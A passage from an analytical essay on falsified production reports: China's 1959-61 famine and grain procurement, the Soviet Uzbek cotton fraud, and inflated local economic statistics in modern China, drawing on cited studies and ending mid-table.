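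The state changed how it set procurement just as harvest reports became unreliable. From 1955 to 1957, according to Fan and colleagues, it estimated the normal yield of each piece of land from earlier years and fixed deliveries for three years. From 1958 it based deliveries on the harvest it expected in the coming year, so an inflated forecast raised what farms owed.

In an invented example, a village of 300 people must deliver 25 percent of its reported harvest.

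| Invented case | Real harvest (tons) | Reported harvest (tons) | State takes (tons) | Share of real harvest | Left per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 250 kg |
| Doubled report | 100 | 200 | 50 | 50% | 167 kg |
| Harvest falls 15%, report unchanged | 85 | 200 | 50 | 59% | 117 kg |

If a report doubles the real harvest, a quota of 25 percent of the reported figure takes half the real harvest. Villagers must also take seed and animal feed from what remains. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, treat 165 kilograms a year as roughly the subsistence level because it was the official minimum ration for city adults who did little physical work. In their county data, the average amount left per person fell below that level during the famine.

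*Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2017) reports that national procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959. By these figures, farms kept about 148 million tons of the 1958 harvest but only 106 million of the 1959 harvest, not counting grain the state later sold back to them. Kasahara and Li's totals imply that procurement rose 23 percent in 1959, whereas Fan and colleagues put the increase at 10 percent in one place and 14.5 percent in another. By all of these figures, the state took more grain in 1959 than in 1958, from a smaller harvest.

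Leaders who believed in the record harvest also worried about how to store and use it. Mao proposed in 1958 that farms sow less grain and rest the soil, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares that year to 116 million in 1959. A shortage of farm workers may have contributed to the drop, but the reduced sowing is still the best evidence that the leadership believed the reports, since a government expecting hunger has little reason to plant less.

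Workers had begun leaving farming before the false harvest figures came in. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. The false reports can't have caused all of this, but they made it look as though farms could spare the workers, and over 23 million more rural workers moved to the cities in 1959 and 1960.

China's net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.16 million in 1959, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s, and were still 2.66 million in 1960. Kasahara and Li's customs data give slightly different net figures of 4.05 million for 1959 and 2.77 million for 1960. The government wanted foreign currency to buy industrial equipment and repay Soviet loans, so it had a motive to export grain even without a surplus. After the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, the Politburo decided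 to repay the Soviet debt in five years instead of sixteen, but grain exports had already peaked by then.

Two recent studies connect the pressure on local officials to deaths. In the 2022 version of one, Liu and Zhou use the location-based yield targets to estimate that raising a county's target by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between counties, raised its 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand. This is a very large effect, since the national death rate that year was about 25 per thousand.

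The purge of "rightists" in 1957 and 1958 punished many officials for criticising grain policy. A study by He and Wu found that counties with more victims later exaggerated their harvests more and were more likely to take too much grain. An increase from 55 victims to 226 in a county raised the chance of excessive procurement by 11 percentage points and the famine death rate from about 26 to 28 per thousand. Fear from the purge therefore seems to have made the famine worse, though it explains only a small part of the famine. The study has victim numbers for only about two thirds of counties, and local histories often leave such numbers out.

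### How many people died

Fan and colleagues estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years, by comparing official death rates with the average for 1955 to 1957. They obtain 4.08 million for 1959, 10.12 million for 1960 and 2.12 million for 1961. The total of 16.3 million is close to the low end of the published range. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million by Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by Frank Dikötter.

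Local officials hid deaths as well as missing grain, so researchers have to decide how far to trust the official death figures and what to use in their place. For Anhui province, the historian Cao Shuji added up population figures in county histories and found 6.33 million famine deaths between 1958 and 1962. The journalist Yang Jisheng used the official provincial volumes on population and found 2.26 million. *安徽和江西两省“大跃进”及饥荒的比较研究* (2017), which compares Anhui with neighbouring Jiangxi, attributes the gap to the different sources.

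Estimates of the death toll also depend on the assumed normal death rate. China had more than 600 million people, so lowering that rate by one per thousand adds about two million deaths to a three-year estimate. Some estimates cover 1958 to 1962 instead of the three official famine years. Kasahara and Li also cite estimates of 30 to 33 million lost or postponed births, which are separate from the deaths.

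The deaths were unevenly spread. In *政策偏向與1959－1961年農村饑荒*, 葛 and 辛 (2006) report a 1960 death rate of 28.58 per thousand in the countryside and 13.77 in the cities, and blame a grain policy that favoured cities. In Kasahara and Li's sample of 1,803 rural counties, the worst-hit tenth accounted for 52 percent of excess deaths, so a national average could look survivable even when whole districts were starving.

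### Why no correction came

In July and August 1959 the party leadership met at Lushan. (Fan and colleagues mistakenly date the meeting to November.) Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter that criticised the Great Leap and the widespread false reporting of yields but did not mention famine. Mao purged him and began a new campaign against "rightists". That August the government admitted the error Peng had pointed out, cutting its own figure for the 1958 harvest by a third.

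The campaign labeled 3.65 million officials rightists. In 1961 the party found that 70 percent of these labels were wrong, according to Bernstein's (2013) review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents edited by Zhou Xun. Officials who had seen what happened to Peng kept reporting high yields.

A few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959. The centre told them to find their own solutions, and several months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had worsened. The centre was again relying on self-reports, this time from the people it had made responsible for ending the shortage.

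Ordinary people tried to go around these officials by writing to Beijing. The documents Bernstein reviews include six cases in which local authorities intercepted such letters. In one Guizhou county, the party secretary had the police withhold 100 letters. One, addressed to Mao, described exaggerated output and mass starvation. The authorities publicly humiliated its author, who worked in the propaganda department, and reassigned him to hard labour. Some villagers in Shizhu county, Sichuan, walked to other counties to post their letters.

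*大躍進中的糧食問題* (Yang Jisheng, 2008) explains that the state banned private grain trading and took control of prices in 1953. If grain markets had still existed, a sharp rise in the price of rice would have revealed the shortage even if no one reported it. The press did not reveal it either, and the *People's Daily* published hundreds of articles celebrating record yields. Central leaders toured the countryside, but local officials usually staged what they saw.

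The grain shortage became apparent when farms failed to meet their quotas. But the false harvest reports made it look as if the farms were stealing and hiding grain, and officials searched for it with great violence. In Shizhu they beat and tortured party secretaries, brigade leaders and accountants, who then did the same to villagers. One commune secretary there announced that any official who refused to take part in beatings was a rightist.

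### Xinyang and the visits that broke the cover-up

Xinyang is a farming prefecture in southern Henan, the province where the competition in record yields began. O'Neill's *The politics of death* describes how about a million people starved there between October 1959 and April 1960 because the local government took their food and forcibly kept them from leaving. Later investigators put deaths from hunger and violence at 1.05 million, or 14 percent of the population. Zhang Shufan, then the prefecture's deputy party secretary, recalled that its granaries had been full. *抢粮*, an essay on peasant resistance during the famine, quotes him but disputes the idea that peasants simply waited to die, and gives examples of theft, raids on grain and revolts elsewhere.

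News of Xinyang reached Mao in late October 1960, six months after the worst of the dying there. On 26 October he sent a short note asking Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Premier Zhou Enlai to read a report that day and discuss what to do. The Concord Review's *Great Famine* (2025), which reprints passages from Yang Jisheng's history *Tombstone*, calls this a routine response to what Mao took for an isolated incident. Bernstein describes Mao as deeply shocked, and says the investigations he ordered produced about two thirds of the documents in the collection. Both may be right, since the investigations came after the note. Mao blamed lower-level officials. In 1993 one Xinyang official rejected the term "Xinyang incident" because people had starved in many other places in the spring of 1960. He was defending his own conduct, and South China Morning Post's *Xinyang was not only place* reports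 that he went on doing so until weeks before his death. But the provincial death rates support his claim that people also starved elsewhere.

Mao asked his colleagues to visit different regions and had his own bodyguards report on their home villages, which suggests that he no longer trusted the normal channels. Liu Shaoqi spent about two months in Hunan, his home province, in early 1961. *Glimpses of the early 1960s’ cultural revival in response to desperation* (Jones 2019) describes how a local leader in one village tried to keep Liu's team from talking to the villagers. Liu found Duan Shicheng, an official dismissed as a rightist in 1959, who told him that the village had reported a 1960 crop of 360 tonnes as 600 and that its leaders had persecuted anyone who disagreed. The leaders had also concealed the number of deaths.

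This visit worked where earlier tours had failed partly because Liu stayed long enough to see more than his hosts had arranged. He also found someone who had already lost his post and had less reason to protect the figures. But even Liu, the second most powerful man in China, struggled to get wary farmers to tell the truth.

The government then reduced procurement, sent millions of workers back to their villages and imported 5.81 million tons of grain in 1961. Excess deaths fell by almost four fifths that year.

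### A test of who knew

Fan and colleagues try to infer who knew about the famine from what officials did with grain. The centre decided how much each province sent elsewhere, while from 1958 provincial leaders decided how much procured grain to sell back to peasants. They reason that the centre would have taken less grain from provinces it knew were starving, and that provincial leaders who knew of the famine would have resold more.

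The study uses data from 28 provinces for 1954 to 1966 and compares each province's grain flows with its own average for 1955 to 1957. It uses four measures of the famine's severity: the fall in grain output, official death rates, the number of survivors born in each year, and child deaths that mothers recalled in a 1988 survey. Each measure is tested with and without adjusting for local political radicalism. The regressions also control for population, urbanisation, procurement, rainfall, lasting differences between provinces, and changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

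The simplest version uses the fall in output. The table shows how much grain flows changed, in tons, for every 100 tons that a province's harvest fell below its earlier average.

| Year | Transfers out of the province | Resale to peasants |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (not significant) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (not significant) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (not significant) | +11 |
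| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods damaged harvests, the centre took much less grain from the provinces that suffered. It did not do so again until 1961, though resale had already risen by 1959. The fall in transfers in 1961 is statistically significant in seven of the eight versions of the analysis, but only weakly in three of those seven. The rise in resale in 1959 is also significant in seven. In most versions, the worst-hit provinces sent away more grain in 1959.

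The results are convincing about provincial leaders. Zhou Feizhou's sociological study *“三年自然灾害”时期我国省级政府对灾荒的反应和救助研究* (2003) had already concluded that provincial governments largely knew the truth and tried to help, but that many refused to ask the centre for grain or asked too late. Asking would have meant admitting that their harvest reports were false. The badly hit provinces resold grain to their own peasants while still sending grain to other provinces, and the resold grain often arrived late. *食与权* (Li Longhu, 2011) found the same problem in a district of Guizhou, where large transfers out had left too little grain for resale to prevent famine.

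Grain resale shows that provincial leaders knew grain was missing, but not that they knew how many people were dying. Resale had also risen after the ordinary bad harvests of 1954 and 1956. Central leaders might have noticed the extra resale, but local officials often took grain from state granaries without telling them, as Li Xiannian, the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, later said.

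The evidence that the centre did *not* know is much weaker. Fan and colleagues assume that the centre would have cut transfers if it had known, so their test cannot distinguish a leadership that was ignorant from one that knew and carried on. They justify the assumption on the grounds that peasants were the party's political base, that mass death threatened Mao's position, and that he eventually reversed his policies. These reasons are plausible, but they concern Mao's motives, which the grain data do not measure.

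The centre had also changed the rules in 1958. It fixed each province's net deliveries in advance, based on 1957 levels, and in return let provinces manage the rest. Deliveries fixed this way would not change after a bad harvest, even if the centre knew about it, unless the province asked for the exception allowed for catastrophes. The result for 1959 is firmer than the estimate for 1960, whose margin of error runs from about 10 tons less to 1 ton more per 100 tons of lost harvest, so the centre may have made a modest adjustment in 1960.

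### Could the famine have happened with honest reports?

Meng and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on false reports. They calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death, so the question is why some areas kept so little. Surprisingly, death rates were highest where farms produced the most grain per person. They argue that the state set procurement in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions.

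Suppose two regions have equal populations and each needs 55 tons of grain to survive. The state expects the first to grow 120 tons and the second to grow 80. It plans to take 50 tons from the first and 10 from the second, leaving each with 70. Both harvests then fall by 15 percent, but the state still takes the same amounts. The first region grows 102 tons and keeps 52, which is less than it needs, while the second grows 68 and keeps 58. People starve in the region that grew more food, even though nobody lied about the harvest.

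Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid grain procurement explains 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths. They reconstructed harvests from weather, land and population so that false reports would not distort the result. Fan and colleagues object that procurement was not always rigid. Before 1959, a province whose harvest fell by 100 tons usually delivered about 25 tons less, and this link disappeared only in 1959 and 1960. Kasahara and Li's county data support a position between the two, showing that procurement became much less flexible during the Great Leap. False reports could have caused some of this rigidity, because the central government could not adjust quotas to the real harvest without knowing its size.

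Career incentives could also have led officials to hand over grain that their people needed. In a 2011 study, James Kung and Shuo Chen argue that officials delivered too much grain to win promotion. Meng and colleagues report that the study attributes about 16 percent of deaths to political radicalism. A follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compares full members of the party's Central Committee with alternates, who ranked just below them. The gap in procurement between the two groups was three times as wide among those ranked close to the dividing line as it was overall. Officials could have done this without lying about the harvest. But if a starving province delivered its full quota, the grain would have made any false report of its harvest more believable.

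Others put more weight on bad planning. In an early draft of an article that Wei Li and Dennis Yang published in 2005, An and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the collapse in grain output to excessive procurement, which left peasants too weak to work well. They attribute another 29 percent to the diversion of labour and other resources to industry, and 16 percent to bad weather. In their account, planners expected collective farming to produce a leap in productivity, and falsified reports encouraged them. The planners' optimism came first, though, so honest reports might have shortened the disaster without preventing it.

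Kasahara and Li estimate how much lower excess deaths would have been in 1960 if one factor at a time had stayed as it was in 1957.

| Factor kept at its 1957 level | Fall in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 61% |
| Farm output | 45% |
| Rules linking procurement to harvests | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the factors overlap. For instance, lower exports would also have reduced procurement. False reporting has no row because it could have acted through several of these factors, and no study has isolated its share of the deaths.

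### What Mao knew

Mao knew about starvation well before October 1960. In October 1958 he expressed concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan. A report by the state news agency Xinhua in January 1959 listed deaths from famine-related swelling in several provinces, including 7,465 in just four prefectures of Henan. Li Ruojian points out in *大饑荒形成過程中的體制失敗* that such reports went to middle-ranking and senior officials, who therefore can't have been wholly ignorant. In spring 1959 Mao worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starving.

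At a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, Mao said that when food was short it was "better to let half the people die" so that the other half could eat. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, takes this as evidence that Mao knew about the horror and pressed for more grain anyway. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole, partly because Mao acted at other times to prevent deaths. But Bernstein also thinks such remarks encouraged subordinates to collect grain at any cost. At the same meeting, Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop. In the next procurement season the state took 39.7 percent, or 28 percent after subtracting the grain it resold.

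Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) describes how Mao condemned the Great Leap's abuses in late 1958 and recognised that pressure on officials had helped cause them. After Lushan, he revived the same policies with even more pressure. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have expected similar or greater harm and wilfully ignored what he had learned.

By mid-1959 Mao had enough information to know that he needed an independent check on the harvest and on deaths. He punished the people most likely to provide one, which made the reports he received worse. He may not have known the scale of the famine in early 1960, but he had caused much of that ignorance himself. This account fits the evidence better than either complete ignorance or a fully informed decision to let millions die.

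Provincial leaders could still make their own choices. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county data to argue that Mao and the central leadership were not solely responsible, though he agrees that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths. The neighboring provinces of Anhui and Jiangxi had the same national leaders, but by Cao's figures, 18.4 percent of Anhui's population died in the famine, compared with 1.1 percent of Jiangxi's.

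## The Uzbek cotton affair, 1975 to 1989

From 1978 to 1983, officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported about 4.5 million tons of cotton that did not exist, and the state paid 2.9 billion rubles for it. The republic's leaders issued these totals in 1986, during a purge. In *The Last Purge*, a history of the affair, Cucciolla (2026) calls that purge the largest and last of the post-Stalin Soviet Union.

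### A quota of six million tons

Uzbekistan was the largest cotton producer in the Soviet Union, which wanted to avoid importing cotton. Under Sharaf Rashidov, the republic's party leader from 1959 to 1983, cotton took up two thirds of the farmland, according to *“AK ALTIN”IN KARA KADERİ* (Shokirova, 2022). The republic's infrastructure depended on how well it met its cotton plans, so a missed quota could hurt the population as well as the leadership. Planners demanded more cotton each year without allowing for exhausted soil or bad weather, even though Uzbekistan lies further north than any other cotton producer.

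The five-year plan that began in 1976 called for six million tons of raw cotton a year. Cucciolla's doctoral thesis, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017), argues that the Uzbek leadership's political survival came to depend on reaching this figure, whatever the consequences. In the 1970s Moscow governed Central Asia through local leaders who guaranteed loyalty and built their own networks of clients. If Rashidov had said that the land could not yield six million tons, Moscow would have had a reason to look for someone who would promise it. Islam Karimov, who took over the republic in 1989, later said that Moscow had removed leaders who objected and chosen obedient ones who offered to complete a five-year plan in two years. Karimov had an interest in blaming Moscow, but Riazan's leaders had faced much the same pressure in 1959.

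Uzbekistan more than doubled its cotton production under Rashidov. Falsely reported cotton probably made up about an eighth of the reported total in his last years, so most of that growth must have been real.

### From the field to the mill

Officials could start falsifying figures before the harvest. The Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told* reported charges that officials had overstated the amounts of cotton planted, harvested and sold, and had diverted state money meant for new fields, irrigation and warehouses. Reporting fields that did not exist made a larger harvest believable, because the reported yield per hectare did not have to rise.

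Farms took their cotton to a state collection point, where staff weighed it and recorded how much the state had bought. To inflate the total at this stage, someone had to record cotton that had not arrived or accept something else as cotton. A case from 2018, long after independence, shows how little the staff could do about it. A worker at a collection point in the Andijan region told a reporter that bags of sand had been turning up in the cotton for over a week. When the staff complained, officials told them to work quietly and not interfere. Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan* (2018) reports that the head of the district had ordered the sand.

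The cotton then went to a gin, a plant that separates the fibre from the seeds. In an invented example, a farm delivers 87 tons of raw cotton but gets a receipt for 100, and a third of the weight of raw cotton is fibre. According to its books, the gin should produce 33 tons of fibre, but it can produce only 29. Its director can write off the missing four tons as waste, or persuade a textile mill to sign for fibre it never received. The mill would then have to explain why it made less cloth.

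It is unclear how often mills signed for missing fibre and how often gins wrote it off. Pasilov, a historian in Tashkent, lists farm chairmen, foremen and directors of cotton factories among the people punished in *“Cotton case” in Uzbekistan*. In early 1984 the KGB arrested factory directors in Russia as well as in Uzbekistan, which suggests some of the buyers had cooperated. Pasilov adds that the heads of some ministries in Moscow took part in the corruption.

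Lower-level officials often needed only an order to take part. Associated Press' *Soviets Uncover Massive Corruption*, a summary of a January 1988 exposé in *Pravda*, mentions many minor officials who had little choice. Investigators told *Pravda* that an official could either leave the post or live by "the law of criminals".

Higher-ranking officials were paid for their cooperation. *Up Against the “Mafia”* (Loshak, 1988), a newspaper profile of the chief investigator, Telman Gdlian, describes payments by Abduvakhid Karimov, the party leader of the Bukhara region (not the later president). The court that sentenced Karimov to death found that Rashidov had received 300,000 rubles from Bukhara. Karimov also gave 10,000 rubles to Yuri Churbanov, the Soviet deputy interior minister and Leonid Brezhnev's son-in-law. Churbanov had scolded Karimov in the street because the shops had no cigarettes,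 and he promised not to report the shortage in Moscow in return for the money.

That bribe had nothing to do with cotton, but prosecutors said that Churbanov also sold protection to the people behind the cotton fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Cotton Mafia’ in Spotlight*. Cucciolla stresses that only part of the corruption uncovered in the republic concerned cotton, and points out that many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks.

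### How much cotton and how much money

The best-known estimates come from people with very different interests. In *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization*, Cucciolla (2017) quotes the 1986 decree and cites figures from the historian Andrea Graziosi and from William Clark and Leslie Holmes, who studied Soviet anti-corruption campaigns.

| Who produced the figure | Period | False cotton | Money |
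|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbek party and government decree, 1986 | 1978–83 | 4.548 million tons, or 758,000 a year | 2.866 billion rubles paid |
| Graziosi | Brezhnev era | 270,000 to 340,000 tons a year | – |
| Clark and Holmes | 1976–83 | – | Almost 4 billion rubles |
| Prosecutors and the Soviet press, 1988 | About a decade | More than 1 million tons a year | At least $6.5 billion |
| Gdlian's investigators | 1983 only | Nearly 1 million tons | 250 million rubles embezzled |

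The estimates of the money involved are closer than they appear. The decree's total comes to 478 million rubles a year, and Clark and Holmes's to about 500 million. At the official exchange rate of the late 1980s, $6.5 billion was also roughly 4 billion rubles. The estimates may agree only because they all repeat the same official calculation.

The tonnage is less certain. By the decree's figures, the state paid about 630 rubles for each false ton. At that price, a million tons a year for a decade would have cost more than 6 billion rubles, well above the prosecutors' own total. The prosecutors may have taken the worst year, 1983, as typical. Graziosi's figure is less than half the decree's. He may have been counting fibre, since 758,000 tons of raw cotton would yield about 250,000 tons of fibre, but this is a guess.

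The most reasonable estimate is therefore about 750,000 tons of raw cotton a year, an eighth of a six-million-ton harvest. It still depends on a decree from a party that wanted to blame its dead former leader. The party held Rashidov personally responsible for the corruption and fraud, but he died on 31 October 1983, before officials finished counting that year's harvest. His successor, Inamzhon Usmankhodzhaev, still led the party when it issued the decree, and according to Loshak, Usmankhodzhaev had himself ordered 240,000 of the false tons in 1983.

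The state also paid more than people stole. Of the 2.866 billion rubles in the decree, farms recorded 1.178 billion, or 41 percent, as wages. Wages for imaginary work would have been a convenient source of cash, and according to the decree, officials used much of the money for bribes. The 250 million rubles that Gdlian's team called embezzled is about 40 percent of what a million false tons would have cost. The two shares are so close that the investigators may have counted the wages as the stolen part. The rest went to the farms, and some of it may have paid for growing real cotton.

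Ordinary farm workers did not necessarily benefit. In one village, Gdlian found that the collective farm had not paid wages for six months and that nobody had complained.

### Why exposure came after Brezhnev's death

Soviet leaders had known since at least 1961, from false harvest reports in Tajikistan, that a Central Asian republic could report cotton it had not harvested. Later, party investigators compiled nine volumes of evidence against Yagdar Nasriddinova, a former president of Uzbekistan. She received a reprimand and kept her government apartment in Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brezhnev Directly Linked to Uzbek Corruption*.

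Planners could also check the reported harvests against cloth production. Uzbekistan reported more and more cotton while Soviet production of cotton cloth stagnated or fell. This mismatch did not prove fraud, since the cotton could have been exported or stored, but it was a good reason to check. Soviet sources told the Los Angeles Times that Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, noticed it and looked at satellite photographs, which showed desert where Uzbekistan had reported cotton fields. Andropov summoned Rashidov, got no explanation and ordered the KGB to investigate.

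This account gives Andropov too much credit. He had run the KGB for 15 years under Brezhnev and could presumably have asked for the same evidence then. Rashidov was Brezhnev's political ally, so the more important change in 1982 was probably that Rashidov lost his protector. Staples (2008), in *Soviet Use of Corruption Purges as a Control Mechanism*, goes further and argues that the Kremlin had regularly used such purges under Brezhnev and that the first signs of this one appeared well before 1982. On that view, Moscow was disciplining a republic in its usual way and used the falsified harvest reports as a justification.

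In 1983, investigators began looking into bribery among police and trade officials in Bukhara. Rashidov responded by having the leaders of the republic's KGB moved out of Uzbekistan. After he died, Usmankhodzhaev promised at his grave to produce the six million tons, then had officials add the missing cotton on paper. Reported output that year was therefore about a million tons too high. Gdlian, one of Moscow's investigators, had been in the republic since the spring, but the investigators were looking into bribery and not checking cotton output.

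### The purge

Until mid-1984 Moscow left the republic's leadership largely in place and said little in public. That June the Uzbek Central Committee announced a campaign against corruption throughout farming and industry. By January 1985, according to figures Cucciolla cites, 10 of the 13 regional first secretaries had lost their posts, along with 260 city and district secretaries. People sent the Central Committee dozens of denunciations, many anonymous, and local factions used the campaign against their rivals.

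From 1986 Moscow took more direct control, sending hundreds of officials, most of them Russian, to replace Uzbeks in senior posts. The operation was known as the *krasnyi desant*, or "red landing". Courts sentenced the former cotton minister to death in 1986, Churbanov to 12 years' hard labour in 1988 and Usmankhodzhaev to 12 years in prison in 1989. According to the decree of 1986, over 22,000 people were charged. Managers whom party investigators had caught in the 1940s and 1950s had usually received only a reprimand or a transfer.

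### Organised theft or a republic made to take the blame

Gdlian and his deputy, Nikolai Ivanov, described a mafia that included almost the whole ruling class of Uzbekistan. They had physical evidence for some of this. Photographs showed trunks of money and heaps of gold coins from Karimov's collection in Bukhara. A village potter led Gdlian to 3,000 more gold coins, which the potter had hidden in an irrigation ditch for an official.

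Much of their case also depended on confessions. In 1989 a deputy prosecutor general of the Soviet Union accused them of extorting confessions, in some cases by torture. Viktor Iliukhin, another Soviet prosecutor, accused their team of grossly illegal methods. The complaints therefore came from Soviet prosecutors as well as from the accused and Uzbek nationalists. Uzbek courts reexamined more than 800 sentences in 1990, and in February 1991 the republic's Supreme Court cleared another 1,600 people. Years later it also annulled Usmankhodzhaev's conviction, according to RFE/RL.

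These acquittals are weaker evidence of innocence than they look, because Islam Karimov made rehabilitation a political programme. Cucciolla argues that he used the affair to justify independence and his own rule. Many of those who returned to favour belonged to the elite in which Karimov had made his career. In 1990 one regional party leader called the investigations "a small genocide, a 1937", referring to the worst year of Stalin's terror. A museum in Tashkent still displays the affair alongside Stalin's purges. Karimov was more careful in a 1991 interview, saying that thousands of innocent people had suffered but that not everyone had been wrongly convicted.

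Pasilov criticises Uzbek historians for keeping silent about the crimes. He interviewed many people connected with the case and concluded that top and middle managers had falsified harvest figures for medals and money. Coerced confessions cast doubt on individual convictions and on the sums supposedly paid in bribes, but much less on the false harvests, which are also supported by evidence from cloth production and Pasilov's interviews.

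The Uzbek complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. In The Spectator's *THE KINGDOM OF TAMBURLAINE*, a correspondent in Tashkent heard people ask why corrupt officials in Ukraine and Byelorussia had escaped trial. In *Zone of Silence, “Adylov Case”*, Abashin (2023) uses the life of one disgraced Uzbek farm manager to show how Soviet critics in the 1980s began to present Central Asia as fundamentally different from the rest of the country. False reporting had existed across the Soviet Union for half a century, and Moscow had set the target of six million tons.

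### Why it lasted longer than Riazan

Riazan's meat fraud collapsed in less than two years, whereas the Uzbek fraud lasted at least six and probably eight or more. This was largely because Riazan's farms had to spend cash and give up cattle to support their figures, while Uzbek farms received about 630 rubles for each false ton of cotton and used up nothing to produce it. The Uzbek farms could repeat the fraud the next autumn, and everyone who shared the money had a reason to want them to. The Uzbek figures were also less exaggerated than Riazan's, since roughly seven eighths of the reported cotton was real.

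Larionov and his district secretaries in Riazan sought honours and secure careers, and the record of their fraud contains nothing comparable to the gold found in Bukhara. Moscow had demanded an impossible figure in both cases, and Khrushchev had publicised the Riazan figure himself. In the Uzbek case, a Soviet court convicted Brezhnev's son-in-law of taking bribes. The conviction is evidence that people close to the top profited from corruption in the republic, but it is not evidence that Brezhnev knew how much of the cotton was missing.

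## Output figures under growth targets in China since the 1990s

China no longer has central planning, but its local leaders still have to meet targets, now for growth and investment instead of grain, and their governments still supply many of the figures. In January 2017, Chen Qiufa, the governor of the northeastern industrial province of Liaoning, admitted that its cities and counties had falsified fiscal revenue and other data from 2011 to 2014. Caixin's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017) reports that revenue was inflated by about 20 percent overall, and that some counties claimed twice the true amount.

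### Promotion and growth targets

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to rules of the late 1990s, under which the party began judging local officials on the speed of development and the growth of fiscal revenue, among other things. In a published comment on the study, the economist Wei Xiong describes a tournament in which officials at the same level compete for promotion on economic performance. Local statistical bureaus formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments pay for them and promote their staff.

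In the mid-1990s the provinces' figures for gross domestic product added up to 4 to 6 percent less than the national figure. After 2003 they added up to more, and from 2006 the excess was about 5 percent. This shift is consistent with the new promotion rules, though it came several years after them.

An inflated GDP figure mainly reduces the tax revenue a local government keeps, whereas an inflated harvest report in 1958 could leave villagers without food, because farms owed grain in proportion to the reported harvest. In an example of Xiong's model with invented numbers, a province produces 100 billion yuan, collects 20 percent of that in tax and owes the central government 10 percent of the output it *reports*. If it reports honestly, it keeps 10 billion. If it reports 110 billion, it still collects 20 billion but owes 11 billion, so it keeps 9 billion. A leader who badly wants promotion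 may accept that loss. Fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong may underreport to pay less tax and save some growth to report in a bad year, much as Soviet managers did under the ratchet.

The exaggeration was also far smaller than in 1958, when the provinces reported more than twice their real grain harvest. The national bureau now has other evidence, including economic censuses, vehicle registrations and customs records. It calculates national GDP separately instead of adding up the provinces' figures.

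### What the provinces admitted

Chen Qiufa cited a National Audit Office document that found the deception in Liaoning had misled the central government. Wu (2017), in *Liaoning admits to falsifying data*, adds that the deception had also affected fiscal transfers, the money the central government sends to the provinces. A province has a weaker claim to these transfers if it looks richer than it is.

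Liaoning's governor blamed city and county officials who wanted to advance their careers, according to Fortune (2017). He had taken over the provincial government only in 2015, so he was describing what happened under his predecessors. Caixin's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) reports that the former party chief, Wang Min, fell in a vote-rigging scandal in 2016. Xiong points out that new leaders can use such confessions to obtain larger transfers from the central government, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the earlier fraud. But an investigation two years earlier had already found revenue inflated by at least 20 percent across Liaoning and two neighbouring provinces, according to Caixin's *What’s Behind China’s Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017).

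Inner Mongolia later cut about 290 billion yuan from its 2016 industrial output figure. Tianjin's Binhai district had overstated its GDP, but the city government claimed that this had not affected the citywide figure.

Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, according to Wei (2026) in *Just how far are China’s local officials going in falsifying performance data?* The city had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then put a price on the plots, and the companies paid that price to the finance department, which recorded the money as revenue and returned it to them as "compensation". One plot went through this process as many as 18 times.

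### Checking output against taxes, electricity and freight

Chen and colleagues first compare industrial output with receipts from value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between what they sell and what they buy. A national computer network matches the tax that sellers charge with the tax that buyers deduct, so firms struggle to hide sales to one another. Local governments had little reason to inflate the receipts, because until 2016 they had to pass three quarters of them to the central government.

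If tax rates and enforcement stay the same, tax receipts and industrial output should grow at about the same rate. From 2009 to 2016, tax receipts grew by about 5.3 percent a year, roughly 3.4 percentage points less than official industrial output. Industry made up about a third of the economy, so correcting its output to match tax receipts lowers estimated GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. Correcting trade and construction as well lowers it by a total of 1.8 points a year for 2010 to 2016.

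The national bureau was already subtracting about 5 percent from the provinces' total, but a constant correction gives the right growth rate only if the exaggeration is also constant, as Nove's law of equal cheating assumes. Chen and colleagues think the exaggeration grew after 2008 while the correction stayed about the same.

In their second method, Chen and colleagues estimate how electricity consumption, rail freight, foreign trade, national tax revenue and night-time light moved with each province's industrial output from 2000 to 2007, then use the relationship to predict output in later years. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, tracked electricity, freight and bank loans in a similar way when he was party secretary of Liaoning. Chen and colleagues leave out loans because a borrowing boom after 2008 changed how lending related to production.

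The table shows average yearly growth before adjusting for inflation, calculated from their annual estimates. The last row leaves out light and tax data, which do not cover the whole period.

| Source of the estimate | 2010–11 | 2012–16 |
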